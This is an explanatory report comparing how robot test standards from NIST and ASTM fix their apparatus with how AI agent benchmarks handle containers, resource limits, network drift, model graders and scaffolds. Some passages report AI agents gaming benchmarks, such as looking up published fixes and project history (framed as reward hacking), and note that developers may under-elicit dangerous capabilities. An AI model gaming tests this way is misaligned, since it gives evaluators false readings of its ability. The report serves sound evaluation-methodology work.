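Test designers can spread an apparatus by publishing drawings or by supplying finished copies. In 2015, a US military office that deals with improvised bombs held four training exercises for bomb technicians, each with the same seven lanes. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi report that more than 200 technicians took part, with more than 100 robots, and that the lanes held 30 standard and draft tests.

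Each lane was 3 m wide and 10 m long, and the whole facility measured about 15 by 30 m. The parts were interchangeable, so a team could turn any lane into any other. The facility fitted into eight boxes on one truck and took six to eight hours to set up. After the exercises, two of the facilities stayed open all year. At the time, more than ten sites worldwide had the full test suite, and several dozen had parts of it.

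When every site uses identical lanes, differences in the ramps and doors cannot cause their results to disagree. But copies from the same workshop can share a mistake, such as ramps cut too steep, and comparing the sites would not reveal it. To check that the drawings are complete, someone has to build the apparatus from them alone, rather than use a supplied copy.

NIST plans to use both methods for humanoid robots. Under its April 2026 proposal, NIST would build a limited number of copies of the test apparatus and give them free to participating US manufacturers and established regional test sites. It would also publish the designs and 3D models, so others could build the apparatus or use a virtual copy to train robots. The tasks may still change, and NIST has asked manufacturers whether the tasks cover the minimum that a humanoid should be able to do.

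Such a benchmark would provide an agreed way to measure what humanoids can do. Aaron Prather, who directs ASTM's robotics programme, says in The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) that none exists and that "marketing videos have filled the gap".

Manufacturers could test their robots on their own copy of the test, at NIST, or at another participating site. They would share the results with NIST under agreements that protect their intellectual property, and NIST would publish combined results to show the state of the art. This arrangement may persuade more companies to take part. But if the published results do not identify individual robots, outsiders could not check whether a robot scores the same at its maker's site as at an independent one.

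### Recording what a standard cannot fix

NIST can design one set of ramps for many emergencies, but an industrial robot has to work with the parts, floors and lighting of its particular factory. That is why many standards from F45, ASTM's committee on industrial robots, are practices for recording the conditions of a test. They cover a driverless vehicle's surroundings and obstacles, deliberate impairment of its communications and, in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Recording the A-UGV Test Configuration* (2018), its hardware and software settings. A test method can refer to these practices instead of repeating them.

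ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) measures how a driverless vehicle reacts when something appears so close in front that the vehicle may not be able to stop in time. A technician pushes a cylinder into the vehicle's path while a video camera records the vehicle against a grid on the floor. The video shows when the vehicle detects the cylinder and how much it slows before any collision.

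The cylinder represents a human leg and must be exactly 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall. Testers can choose how to move it into the path, for example on a small cart or hanging from a rope. The vehicle must start from the same place and at the same angle every time, but testers may either mark the place with tape or line up two posts in a camera's view. They must check that the camera's average frame rate is within 5% of its setting, because the speed calculation depends on it. A phone timer is good enough for this check. Laboratories record the light, temperature, humidity and ground surface under the separate practice for environmental conditions.

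The test uses video from an external camera partly so that manufacturers and customers have the same evidence. A manufacturer may be able to read the vehicle's internal logs and confirm that it braked, but a customer often can't.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Grasp-Type Robot End-Effectors* (2026), or F3756-26, specifies an instrument for testing robot hands. The hand grips an object that is split into parts and fitted with load cells (force sensors), which measure the grip force and any outside force on the object. Many robot hands can measure their own grip force, but those readings depend on the properties of the hand under test. If one hand's sensors read 20% too high, it would seem 20% stronger than an identical hand with accurate sensors. The independent instrument measures both hands in the same way, whatever arm or camera system they belong to.

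ASTM designed the instrument for tests of grasp strength, slip resistance, grasp efficiency and cycle time. According to ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.05 on Grasping and Manipulation*, the tests of strength, slip resistance and cycle time were still proposals in May 2026, so the committee agreed on the instrument before it agreed on those tests. This order is sensible because laboratories with different force gauges could measure different strengths for the same hand even if they followed the same procedure.

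The subcommittee's other active standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Measuring Mobile Manipulator Performance* (2025), or F3713-25, applies to robots that combine an arm with a moving base. It covers the workpiece, the object the robot works on, and is 45 pages long, compared with ten for the ramp test. Testers record the workpiece's physical properties and any adjustable parts. The draft, ASTM's *New Practice for Measuring Mobile Manipulator Performance*, also lists the coordinate systems, the reference markers and the targets that the robot must reach at a particular position and angle. It includes a completed report for an example apparatus, but laboratories don't have to use that apparatus.

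A good record lets a second laboratory rebuild the first one's workpiece, but it does not make different workpieces equivalent. If one laboratory tests a robot on a flat table and another uses a curved aircraft panel, their scores are not comparable, even if both follow F3713. To compare robots across sites, laboratories need to choose the same object and describe it in the same way.

F45 is therefore also designing a common test table. *ASTM developing testing standards for mobile manipulators* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2024) describes how a robot drives around the table while its arm follows an S-shaped track or inserts pegs. The top can lie flat, tilt to 45° or stand upright, and a shaker can make it vibrate. ASTM plans to standardise the design and publish building instructions. Copying the table would not make test sites identical, however. Omar Aboul-Enein, a committee member who helped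 develop the approach at NIST, cautions that real sites can still have unexpected features, such as a dip in the laboratory floor.

The physical design of NIST's assembly task boards is further along than their standardization. Each board is a panel of small jobs, such as inserting parts and joining connectors. NIST provides instructions, cutting files and 3D-printing files for the first board, and the University of Massachusetts Lowell sells finished copies. For the fourth board, NIST specifies the material, thickness and size to keep the board's properties from varying, but lets builders use wires of any four different colours.

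Researchers often need parts that the original boards lack, so they make their own versions. ASTM's *New Practice for Robotic Assembly Task Boards*, begun in July 2023, would specify how to document the parts, dimensions and design of these versions. A companion draft would set the procedure for running a test. Both were still proposals in May 2026, so laboratories that build identical boards from NIST's files can follow NIST's recommendations for running and scoring the tests, but have no ASTM standard for doing so.

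## Can a software test environment be specified as exactly?

Software seems to avoid the main difficulty in building test ramps, which is that no two plywood ramps are exactly alike. Agent tests usually run in a container, an isolated process with its own files and network settings. The container starts from an image, a fixed snapshot of files such as the faulty program, its libraries and the tools. Two laboratories that download the same image have the same files down to the last bit, and they can confirm this by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from the contents.

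But an image fixes only the files. A running agent also uses memory, processor time, a network and a clock, which can differ between two laboratories with identical images. Some of these differences change scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models.

### Copying an image and rebuilding it

Testers who use Docker, the most common container software, can publish either the image itself or a Dockerfile, which is a short recipe for building it. The image corresponds to the finished ramp and the Dockerfile to the drawing. A Dockerfile is easy to read and change, but it may contain a line such as "install this library" without giving a version, so someone who builds from it next year may get a different version.

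In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) measured how well recipes last by repeating 5,298 builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, only 72% still produced an image, and no new image had the same hash as the original. Even a changed timestamp alters a hash, so they also compared the installed software packages in 1,096 pairs of old and new images. Every package had the same version in only 70 pairs.

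Many of the differences that change an environment's hash are harmless, but the hash can't be used to tell which ones. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) traces mismatched hashes to timestamps, leftover caches and log files, and to library versions that the recipe left open. An old log file probably affects an agent about as little as a ramp's colour affects a robot, but a new library version might break the task.

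Testers can avoid the problem by sharing the finished image, but someone has to keep it available. Malka and colleagues found where 3,620 of the original images had been published, and 2,079 of them were no longer accessible.

An image can also depend on undocumented steps. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes a system in which an agent builds test tasks and the software then replays the agent's scripts in a fresh container. In 108 of 198 tasks, a stage that had worked in the agent's own container failed in the fresh one, usually because the build relied on something the agent had installed or left behind.

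### Memory limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. The suite recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed it briefly.

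The engineers then ran the suite with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

Most of the gain came from letting agents use methods that had been impossible with fewer resources, rather than from preventing crashes. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than noise, because most of the agents that ran out of memory would have failed anyway. Above three times, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points.

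In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing many data-science libraries and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. The limit therefore affects which approach succeeds. Two sufficiently different memory limits make two different tests, as two sufficiently different widths of a ramp course do.

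The effect depends on the suite. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten repetitions each, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that each task specify a guaranteed minimum and a higher ceiling at which the container stops. The two should be close enough that scores at them differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met this condition. This tolerance is based on an experiment, but scores within it still differed by almost 2 points, so a small effect may remain.

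Resources can also interact. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs that the AI company Z.ai made to the same suite's environments. In one task, the container exposed so many processor cores that a build started too many parallel jobs and ran out of memory, so Z.ai reduced the number of cores exposed. Elsewhere it installed a utility whose absence had crashed the agent. According to Z.ai, the environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

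### Time limits and busy servers

Buchanan and colleagues also extended the time limits on a repaired version of the suite, Terminal-Bench 2.1, to up to 32 times the original. At the standard limits, more than half of the failed repetitions had run out of time. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points lower with a slower scaffold than with a faster one, but most of that gap disappeared with the longer limits.

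Under a time limit, an agent's score depends partly on server speed, because the model usually runs on a company's servers and waiting for them uses up the same minutes as solving the task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that installing software and retrying failed requests also use this time, and that the servers need enough capacity for all the repetitions running at once. A laboratory that runs a hundred repetitions in parallel could therefore get lower scores than one that runs ten, even with identical containers. Removing the time and memory limits raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks.

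Anthropic's engineers have also seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the servers are busier at some hours. They have not measured this effect formally.

Laboratories often set their own time or memory limits. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) multiplies the time limits of Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 12, up to 12 hours. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with container memory limited to 16 GB. A reader who sees only the suite's name beside a score would not know about either setting.

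Sometimes even the list of tasks differs. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A model's score on the full suite could fall anywhere within a range of 4.6 percentage points, depending on how it would have done on the other 23 tasks.

A faster interface can make an agent's whole task slower. In tests where agents operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, two or three seconds usually pass between an action and the next screenshot. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) cut this delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. The screenshot could then arrive before the computer had responded. In one run, an agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot without it, and saw the window only in a second screenshot 5.8 seconds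 later. Extra waiting and extra steps can outweigh the time saved.

When a test measures how fast an agent's code runs, the processor is part of the test apparatus. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) therefore specifies the exact processor model, number of cores and memory of its host machines. A test that only checks whether a bug is fixed can probably run on more varied hardware.

### Open networks and changing websites

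Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with fixed, prebuilt images, but its tasks could still reach the internet. Buchanan and colleagues found that changes in outside packages, websites or services had affected 12 of the 89 tasks within months of release. An earlier count, in Terminal-Bench's May 2026 release note, was nine.

Such drift usually makes a task harder or impossible, but it can also raise scores. In one typesetting task, a broken build left the grader without the material it needed to check the answer, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

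To detect drift, maintainers can rerun a known-correct reference solution. If it passed last month and fails today, the environment or the grader has probably changed. But this check covers only the parts of the environment that the reference solution and the grader use. An agent that solves the task differently may depend on a website that neither of them uses.

Closing the network removes this source of drift, but it can also change what the test measures. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor reports tests of agents on real bugs whose repairs are already public. The tests compared normal access with a setup in which agents could reach only package servers and could not see the project's history. The restrictions lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model from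 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of the older Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than a point. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a test of engineering work on AI servers, closed its network after a pilot in which all three models retrieved published material specific to the tasks.

Programmers look things up at work, so a test may reasonably allow agents to do the same. But testers should not compare scores obtained with network access to scores obtained without it, just as they should not compare results from the figure-of-eight path on the ramps to results from the zig-zag path.

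Tests of web research cannot simply block network access, but they can use saved pages, as BrowseComp-Plus does. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with the same scaffold on the live web and on saved pages. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Test | Model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 |
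| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 68.3 |

All four scores were higher on the saved pages, but by very different amounts. On the first test, the gap between the two models shrank from 46.5 points on the live pages to 19.5 on the saved ones. On the second, it grew from 4.3 points to 35.0. A tester therefore cannot convert live-page scores to saved-page scores by adding a constant.

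Some live runs failed because pages had disappeared, blocked automated visitors, or came back full of advertising. But the saved collections also gave agents less irrelevant material to search through, because Zhu, Li and colleagues built them from the tests' official reference sources and checked the contents by hand. They therefore warn against attributing the differences between live and saved runs to changes in the web. To isolate the effect of those changes, testers could save the results of an ordinary live search, including irrelevant pages, and replay them.

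The specification also needs a rule for the clock, because a program that checks whether a password or certificate has expired may behave differently next year, even in an identical image. Testers can give the sandbox a false date, but if it has open network access, secure websites may then appear to have invalid certificates.

### Graders that are models

If the grader is itself a language model, testers have to keep it constant too. A company that hosts the model can update or withdraw it, and the grading instructions can also change. The verdicts may then change even if the files in the sandbox stay the same.

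Buchanan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much the choice of model matters. They gave several models the same written criteria and asked them which of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks were defective. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed on 20 of the tasks. The models judged tasks rather than agents' work, but they applied a written standard to complicated evidence, as a grader does.

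Under Terminal-Bench's sensible rule, testers must run the agents again if the maintainers change the agent's environment, but can regrade the saved results if only the grader changes. The grader includes the settings of any model that acts as a judge. Regrading is possible only if laboratories keep the final state of every repetition.

### Four ways to package an environment

Test designers control these variations in several ways. They run the grader in a separate sandbox, so leftovers from the agent's work cannot affect it. They restore a saved snapshot before each repetition. They also host their own websites, as WebArena does. WebArena's tasks all share the same sites, so an agent's changes during one task could affect the next. Its designers recommend running the tasks one after another.

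Other projects try to package such techniques for many tests at once. The table compares four of them.

| System | What it standardises | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect's sandboxing toolkit | How the model's commands reach the sandbox, and terms for describing isolation | The task, its resources and the degree of isolation |
| Harbor | The files that make up a task, with fields for resources, network access and time | The hosting provider, how strictly it enforces limits, and the number of repetitions |
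| CUBE | Commands to start, reset and score a task, and a way to list the resources it needs | Who supplies the resources, and which tools the agent uses |
| UniACE | The scaffold, the format of tasks, and records of steps, time and text processed | The model, each test's own criteria for success, and the choice of live or saved pages |

Inspect is a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the framework stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it when the model requests them. Testers can use simple containers, a cluster of containers, or full virtual machines for high-risk tests. The accompanying guidance classifies isolation by the tools available to the model, the protection of the host machine, and access to the network. The guidance is mainly about safety, so two laboratories could follow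 it fully and still give an agent different amounts of memory.

Harbor, the common format that Shi and colleagues used, is closer to a drawing of the apparatus. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a folder with an instruction, an environment, a test script and, optionally, a reference solution. Another file lists the processor cores, memory, storage and time limits. But Harbor's *Managing Resources* describes enforcement as a separate policy that depends on the hosting provider, and Anthropic ran into this kind of difference in enforcement. Whoever runs the test can also multiply the time limits.

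Moving a task between systems can change it further. Meridian Labs maintains software that runs Harbor tasks in Inspect. According to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, this software ignores the agent's time limit in the task file, and its resource settings overwrite those in one of the environment files. Two laboratories could therefore run tests from the same folder with different time limits.

*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common interface that would let any testing platform run any agent test. Test designers state what resources a task needs, and the platform determines how to supply them. Every package must include a few sample tasks and a scripted agent that is guaranteed to solve them. If the script does not get full marks, the installation is faulty. Further checks confirm that a reset restores the same state, that parallel copies do not affect one another,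 and that the test stays within its stated resources.

Of the four systems, CUBE comes closest to ASTM's readiness check, because a laboratory can test its copy of the apparatus with a scripted agent instead of a language model. But a scripted agent follows known steps and may need little memory. It can get full marks on two installations even if an agent that installs large libraries scores differently on them. CUBE was at an early stage in March 2026, with nine tests available.

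UniACE describes each test by its instructions, its tools, and the environment in which the tools act. It runs every model in the same scaffold, with a fresh environment for each task. This makes the models' scores easier to compare with one another, but harder to compare with scores from the original tests, which used different scaffolds.

None of these systems has gone through anything like an ASTM ballot. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" and invited comments on a draft guide to voluntary practices.

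### A one-page specification

The empty-password login fault described earlier is simple enough to specify on one page. The specification below is an illustration written for this report in the form of an ASTM method, and no standards body has published it. It assumes that the reference repair and the grader need at most 1.3 GB of memory.

**Test method for repairing an empty-password login fault**

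**1. Scope.** This method measures whether an AI agent can repair the fault without outside information. It does not measure speed or online research, and it has no pass mark.

**2. Apparatus.**

| Property | Requirement | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The published image | Identical hash |
| Memory | 2 GB guaranteed; the container stops at 6 GB | 5% above either value, nothing below |
| Processor | Two cores visible to the container | Any standard 64-bit PC processor |
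| Time | 2 hours from the first instruction | 1 minute either way |
| Network | Closed, except for the connection to the model and a stored copy of the package server | None |
| Clock | Starts at 09:00 UTC on 1 June 2026 | 1 minute either way |
| Grader | The published test program, in a fresh sandbox | Identical hash |

**3. Readiness check.** Run as many copies in parallel as the trial will use.

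- Confirm that the original program lets in a visitor with an empty password and that the grader fails it.
- Apply the reference repair 20 times, resetting the sandbox each time. The grader must pass every one.
- Apply a partial repair that blocks an empty password but not a missing one. The grader must fail it.
- Reset the sandbox and confirm that the files match the published image.

A test report should state the hosting provider, how it enforces limits, the processor model, the number of parallel copies, and the date and time of each repetition. It should also list peak memory, the response times of the AI model's server, and every repetition that reached a limit. It should identify the AI model and the scaffold separately.

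Results obtained with different images, network rules, time limits or memory ceilings are not comparable. If only the grader has changed, the saved files can be graded again. Results from different providers are comparable if both sites pass the readiness check and meet the tolerances.

Some of these requirements have better evidence than others. The guaranteed memory follows the rule Buchanan and colleagues used for repairs, allowing at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need. Here that is 1.95 GB, which we round up to 2 GB. The ceiling of three times the guarantee comes from Anthropic's experiment on a different set of tasks, so it needs checking on this one. The two-hour limit is a guess. Testers could check it by giving several agents much more time and seeing whether any repairs succeed after two hours.

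The readiness check can miss intermittent faults. If a fault in the sandbox made the reference repair fail 10% of the time, the installation would still have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing all 20 runs.

The specification requires laboratories to record the response times of the model's server but does not set them, because an outside laboratory usually cannot control the company's equipment. If two sites get different results and one had much slower responses, they can check whether the delay was the cause. ASTM treats outdoor light and temperature in much the same way.

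### Which properties affect the score?

An exact copy of an environment also reproduces its mistakes. If every laboratory had used the same broken build of the typesetting task, all of them would have given credit for wrong answers. Laboratories also can't tell from a matching hash which other conditions they can safely change. To find out, testers have to vary one condition while holding the rest constant, as Anthropic did with resources.

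Tests that compare environment settings also need enough repetitions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores from single runs differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points because of the agent's randomness. With only one run at each setting, a test could easily miss a 2-point effect of the environment or show one that does not exist.

Software testers can change test conditions more easily than robot testers can. Changing a memory limit takes one line in a file, while testing the effect of ramp angle means cutting new ramps. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed and then chose settings that did not affect the results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

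However, these settings depend on the agents used to choose them. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It processed 21.6 billion tokens (word fragments), while Opus 5 processed 6.5 billion on the same suite. An eight-hour limit may therefore make no difference to one model and lower another's score. Robot builders face the same problem when a legged robot has to use a ramp that suits tracked robots, so testers need to recheck their tolerances for each new kind of agent.

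## What exactly is being tested, and who is at the controls?

A test result means little unless the reader knows which machine produced it, even if the test course was copied perfectly. Robot testers therefore identify the robot's configuration in detail and control who drives it. Agent testers need similar rules, but a software agent can change without anyone noticing, and its developer does not always want the highest score.

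### A name for every configuration

Before a test, testers record the robot's make and model and give its configuration a unique name. For example, a roster of light robots that a US military office considered buying listed the Armadillo twice, once as a bare wheeled base and once with an arm. NIST wants the names so that later testers can assemble the same configuration and buyers can order it.

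A detailed record accompanies the name. Testers weigh the robot and photograph it against a backdrop marked in 20 cm squares to show its size. They take close-ups of the sensors, the radio and the operator's controls. They also list batteries, chargers, tools, spare parts and payloads, and film routine jobs such as changing a track. If someone uses an extra tool during the week, testers add it to the photograph of the tool set, because a bomb squad would have to carry it too.

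ASTM International's ramp standard, E2826, calls for a robot configuration that represents what users will deploy. Developers may enter several configurations, but each must stay the same for all relevant tests, so a developer can't remove a robot's arm for the stair test and put it back for the door test. Changing the configuration during a trial invalidates the trial.

As a general rule, NIST has a robot repeat the whole test suite after any change. When a developer returns to show improvements to the same configuration, the robot instead takes a sample of tests from across the suite, such as endurance, radio range and crossing ramps, to check that it is still compatible with the earlier version.

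### When software changes matter

Under E2826, the robot must generally keep its volume, weight, centre of gravity and major parts, but subtler changes to the system or its software are "harder to track and may typically be disregarded".

This is reasonable for a remote-controlled robot, since a new menu on the operator's screen will rarely affect whether the robot gets over a ramp, but less so for robots that do more by themselves. NIST encourages automatic functions such as self-righting, and the "flight" behaviour that steadied one thrown robot in the air presumably depended on software.

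An AI agent has no weight or centre of gravity, so nearly every change to it is the kind that E2826 disregards. Yet even a sentence in a prompt can affect the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-research test with instructions to return a blank if the agent could not find the answer, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and set a marker to "false". Some models then returned an explanation of why they were abstaining, which lowered their accuracy.

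The format of an agent's commands can matter more. In the UniACE experiments, Zhu, Li and colleagues replaced a database test's plain-text commands with structured tool calls. The score of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, mostly, it seems, because the software could read more of its commands.

Testers may not know that the configuration has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without changing the name customers use to request it. Resellers may also serve the same model at different levels of numerical precision. Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that even identical weights can produce different outputs in different serving software. One small difference can alter every later step.

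A robot tester would notice if someone swapped the robot's tracks overnight, but an agent tester has to check for changes deliberately, for example by running a few fixed tasks before and after the trial. This is similar to running a sample of tests on a returning robot, but a small sample would detect only large changes.

### The developer's best operator

Operators may watch the robot directly while they practise, but during the test they stay where they can't see or hear it. E2826 lists any visual, audible or physical help as a possible fault.

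For tests that support the standards, the developer chooses an expert operator. NIST reasons that "all incentives are aligned", because the developer wants a high score and knows who can achieve it. NIST therefore treats the result as the best the robot can do and says no developer should promise a customer more. The rule also prevents a developer from blaming a poor score on an unskilled operator.

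The expert's score then counts as 100% for rating other operators. A sample form in NIST's guide shows 27 repetitions on the stairs in 15 minutes, or 1.8 per minute. If an expert achieved that rate, a bomb technician who manages 0.9 per minute with the same configuration scores 50%. The comparison helps a squad decide what to fix. More training may help this technician, but if the expert also does badly, the squad probably needs a different robot.

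A developer that wants a high score could also prepare one robot specially for the test. NIST's remedy is for the developer's expert to repeat the tests on the robots the buyer receives. It suggests that these robots should reach at least 80% of the original score.

In most agent tests, nobody is at the controls during a repetition. Engineers put their skill into the scaffold beforehand, when they write the prompt, choose the tools and decide when the agent should retry. The equivalent of the rule about sight and sound is that the scaffold should not give the model any information about the task that it would not have in actual use.

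Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold supplied with τ-bench, the customer-service test, broke this rule. Its prompt contained examples from the test itself, as if a robot's operator could see over the wall. They discovered the leak through automated analysis of the logs, after they had paid for the runs, and excluded the results.

### Is the score for a model or a system?

An agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together. *MedicalHarness* (2026) writes the pair as (m, h), where m is the model and h is the scaffold. The score alone does not show how much each contributed.

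Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that "LLM agent performance" is not a single target. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same test. The difference supports a claim about the models under those conditions if both used the same scaffold, tools and budget, but about two complete systems if each used a scaffold tuned for it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare this to motor racing, where a faster lap does not prove that a car has the better engine.

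Under one proposal, testers would declare two things before a test. The "candidate boundary" defines what they are comparing, such as a model or a complete agent. The "condition policy" states whether they will hold everything else constant or vary it in a planned way. Models and complete agents should then have separate rankings.

A robot test compares complete systems. The score covers the chassis, radio, control station and expert operator together, and NIST does not try to separate their contributions. A buyer of a finished robot has little need for that breakdown, but a company choosing an AI model for its own scaffold needs to know what the model contributes.

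### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare models, scaffolds and tests together. Its software keeps the scaffold separate from the test, so testers can change one without rewriting the other. It also runs repetitions in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours.

The study covers 21,730 repetitions, with nine models on nine tests of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. It cost about $40,000. The newest models date from August 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons between scaffolds are still informative. Few such comparisons existed before. Earlier researchers had run at least four of the models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine tests.

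Scaffolds written for a particular test usually beat a general-purpose scaffold running the same model. They scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

The best scaffold also depended on the model. In the Online Mind2Web test, which has agents use websites, Anthropic's Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Using either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company's models.

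On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the scaffold, but the models also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Higher reasoning settings did not reliably improve accuracy, which was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

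### Should every model use the same scaffold?

The main argument for one fixed scaffold is that it makes differences in score easier to attribute to the models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard where six leading models score within 4.9 points of one another in a common scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moves from that scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code. If each company used its own scaffold, readers could easily mistake a better scaffold for a better model.

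Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two repetitions per task. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the agent's history and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
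|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model ranks first in one column. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by at most 5 points. The variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models.

That ratio partly reflects the design, because the researchers chose models of similar strength and deliberately different scaffolds. They do not claim that it holds generally. The changes in ranking are also less certain than the effect of the scaffold. For example, Kimi leads GPT-5.4 in the middle column by one success in 200 repetitions.

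The argument against a fixed scaffold is that it understates the ability of models that work better in, or were tuned for, another one. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models in four general-purpose scaffolds, with four repetitions per task. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 36.1% and MiniMax M3 scored 30.6% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the open-source OpenCode, MiniMax led with 62.8% to DeepSeek's 32.2%. But on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with long contexts, MiniMax did better in Codex CLI, scoring 87.0% there and 21.0% in OpenCode.

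A common scaffold can also understate the performance customers would get. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, a widely used academic scaffold, and 72% to 75% in xAI's own scaffold. A buyer who plans to use xAI's scaffold would learn little from the lower figure.

But tuned scaffolds don't always do better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Code didn't seem to outperform METR's default scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5, nor did Codex with GPT-5. One of those defaults simply lets the model act, see the result and repeat.

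A well-chosen common scaffold may also be good enough on average. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose a scaffold based on two models' results and applied it to a third model. They picked OpenCode every time. On a 100-point index covering six tests, OpenCode was the best of the four scaffolds for two of the models and 2.66 points behind the best for the third. But the same choice can work badly on a single test, as the LOCA-Bench result shows.

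Testers can run each model both in a common scaffold and in the one its developer recommends. The score from the common scaffold helps to compare models, and the score from the recommended one helps to compare products. To find out whether the ranking depends on the scaffold, testers need to run at least two models in the same two scaffolds, the minimum design that Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend.

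### When is best-case performance the right measure?

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance, for example by improving its prompt, giving it better tools or allowing more attempts. Its closest counterpart in robot testing is having the developer's expert operate the robot. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look incapable, so a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right scaffold yet.

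Outside testers may depend on the developer to tell them how it elicited a model's abilities. METR based its risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on its own results and partly on OpenAI's statements, including some about elicitation.

NIST's argument about incentives applies only to some agent tests. A company selling a coding agent wants a high score, just as a robot developer does. But a high score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, might force the company to add safeguards or delay a release, so it has less reason to look for the best scaffold. For these tests, people who don't benefit from a low score should carry out the elicitation or check it.

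Best-case performance is the right measure of what a system can do at all. Safety testers need it because attackers may build better scaffolds after a model's release. Buyers can use it as an upper limit on what a developer should promise.

An agent's best score from several runs is a poor guide to ordinary use. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports tests of seven models on AI research and development tasks, with three repetitions per task and scores from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.122 when researchers counted only each model's best repetition, but 0.237 when they averaged all three. The weaker models could find competitive solutions but did so less consistently, which matters to a user who runs the agent only once.

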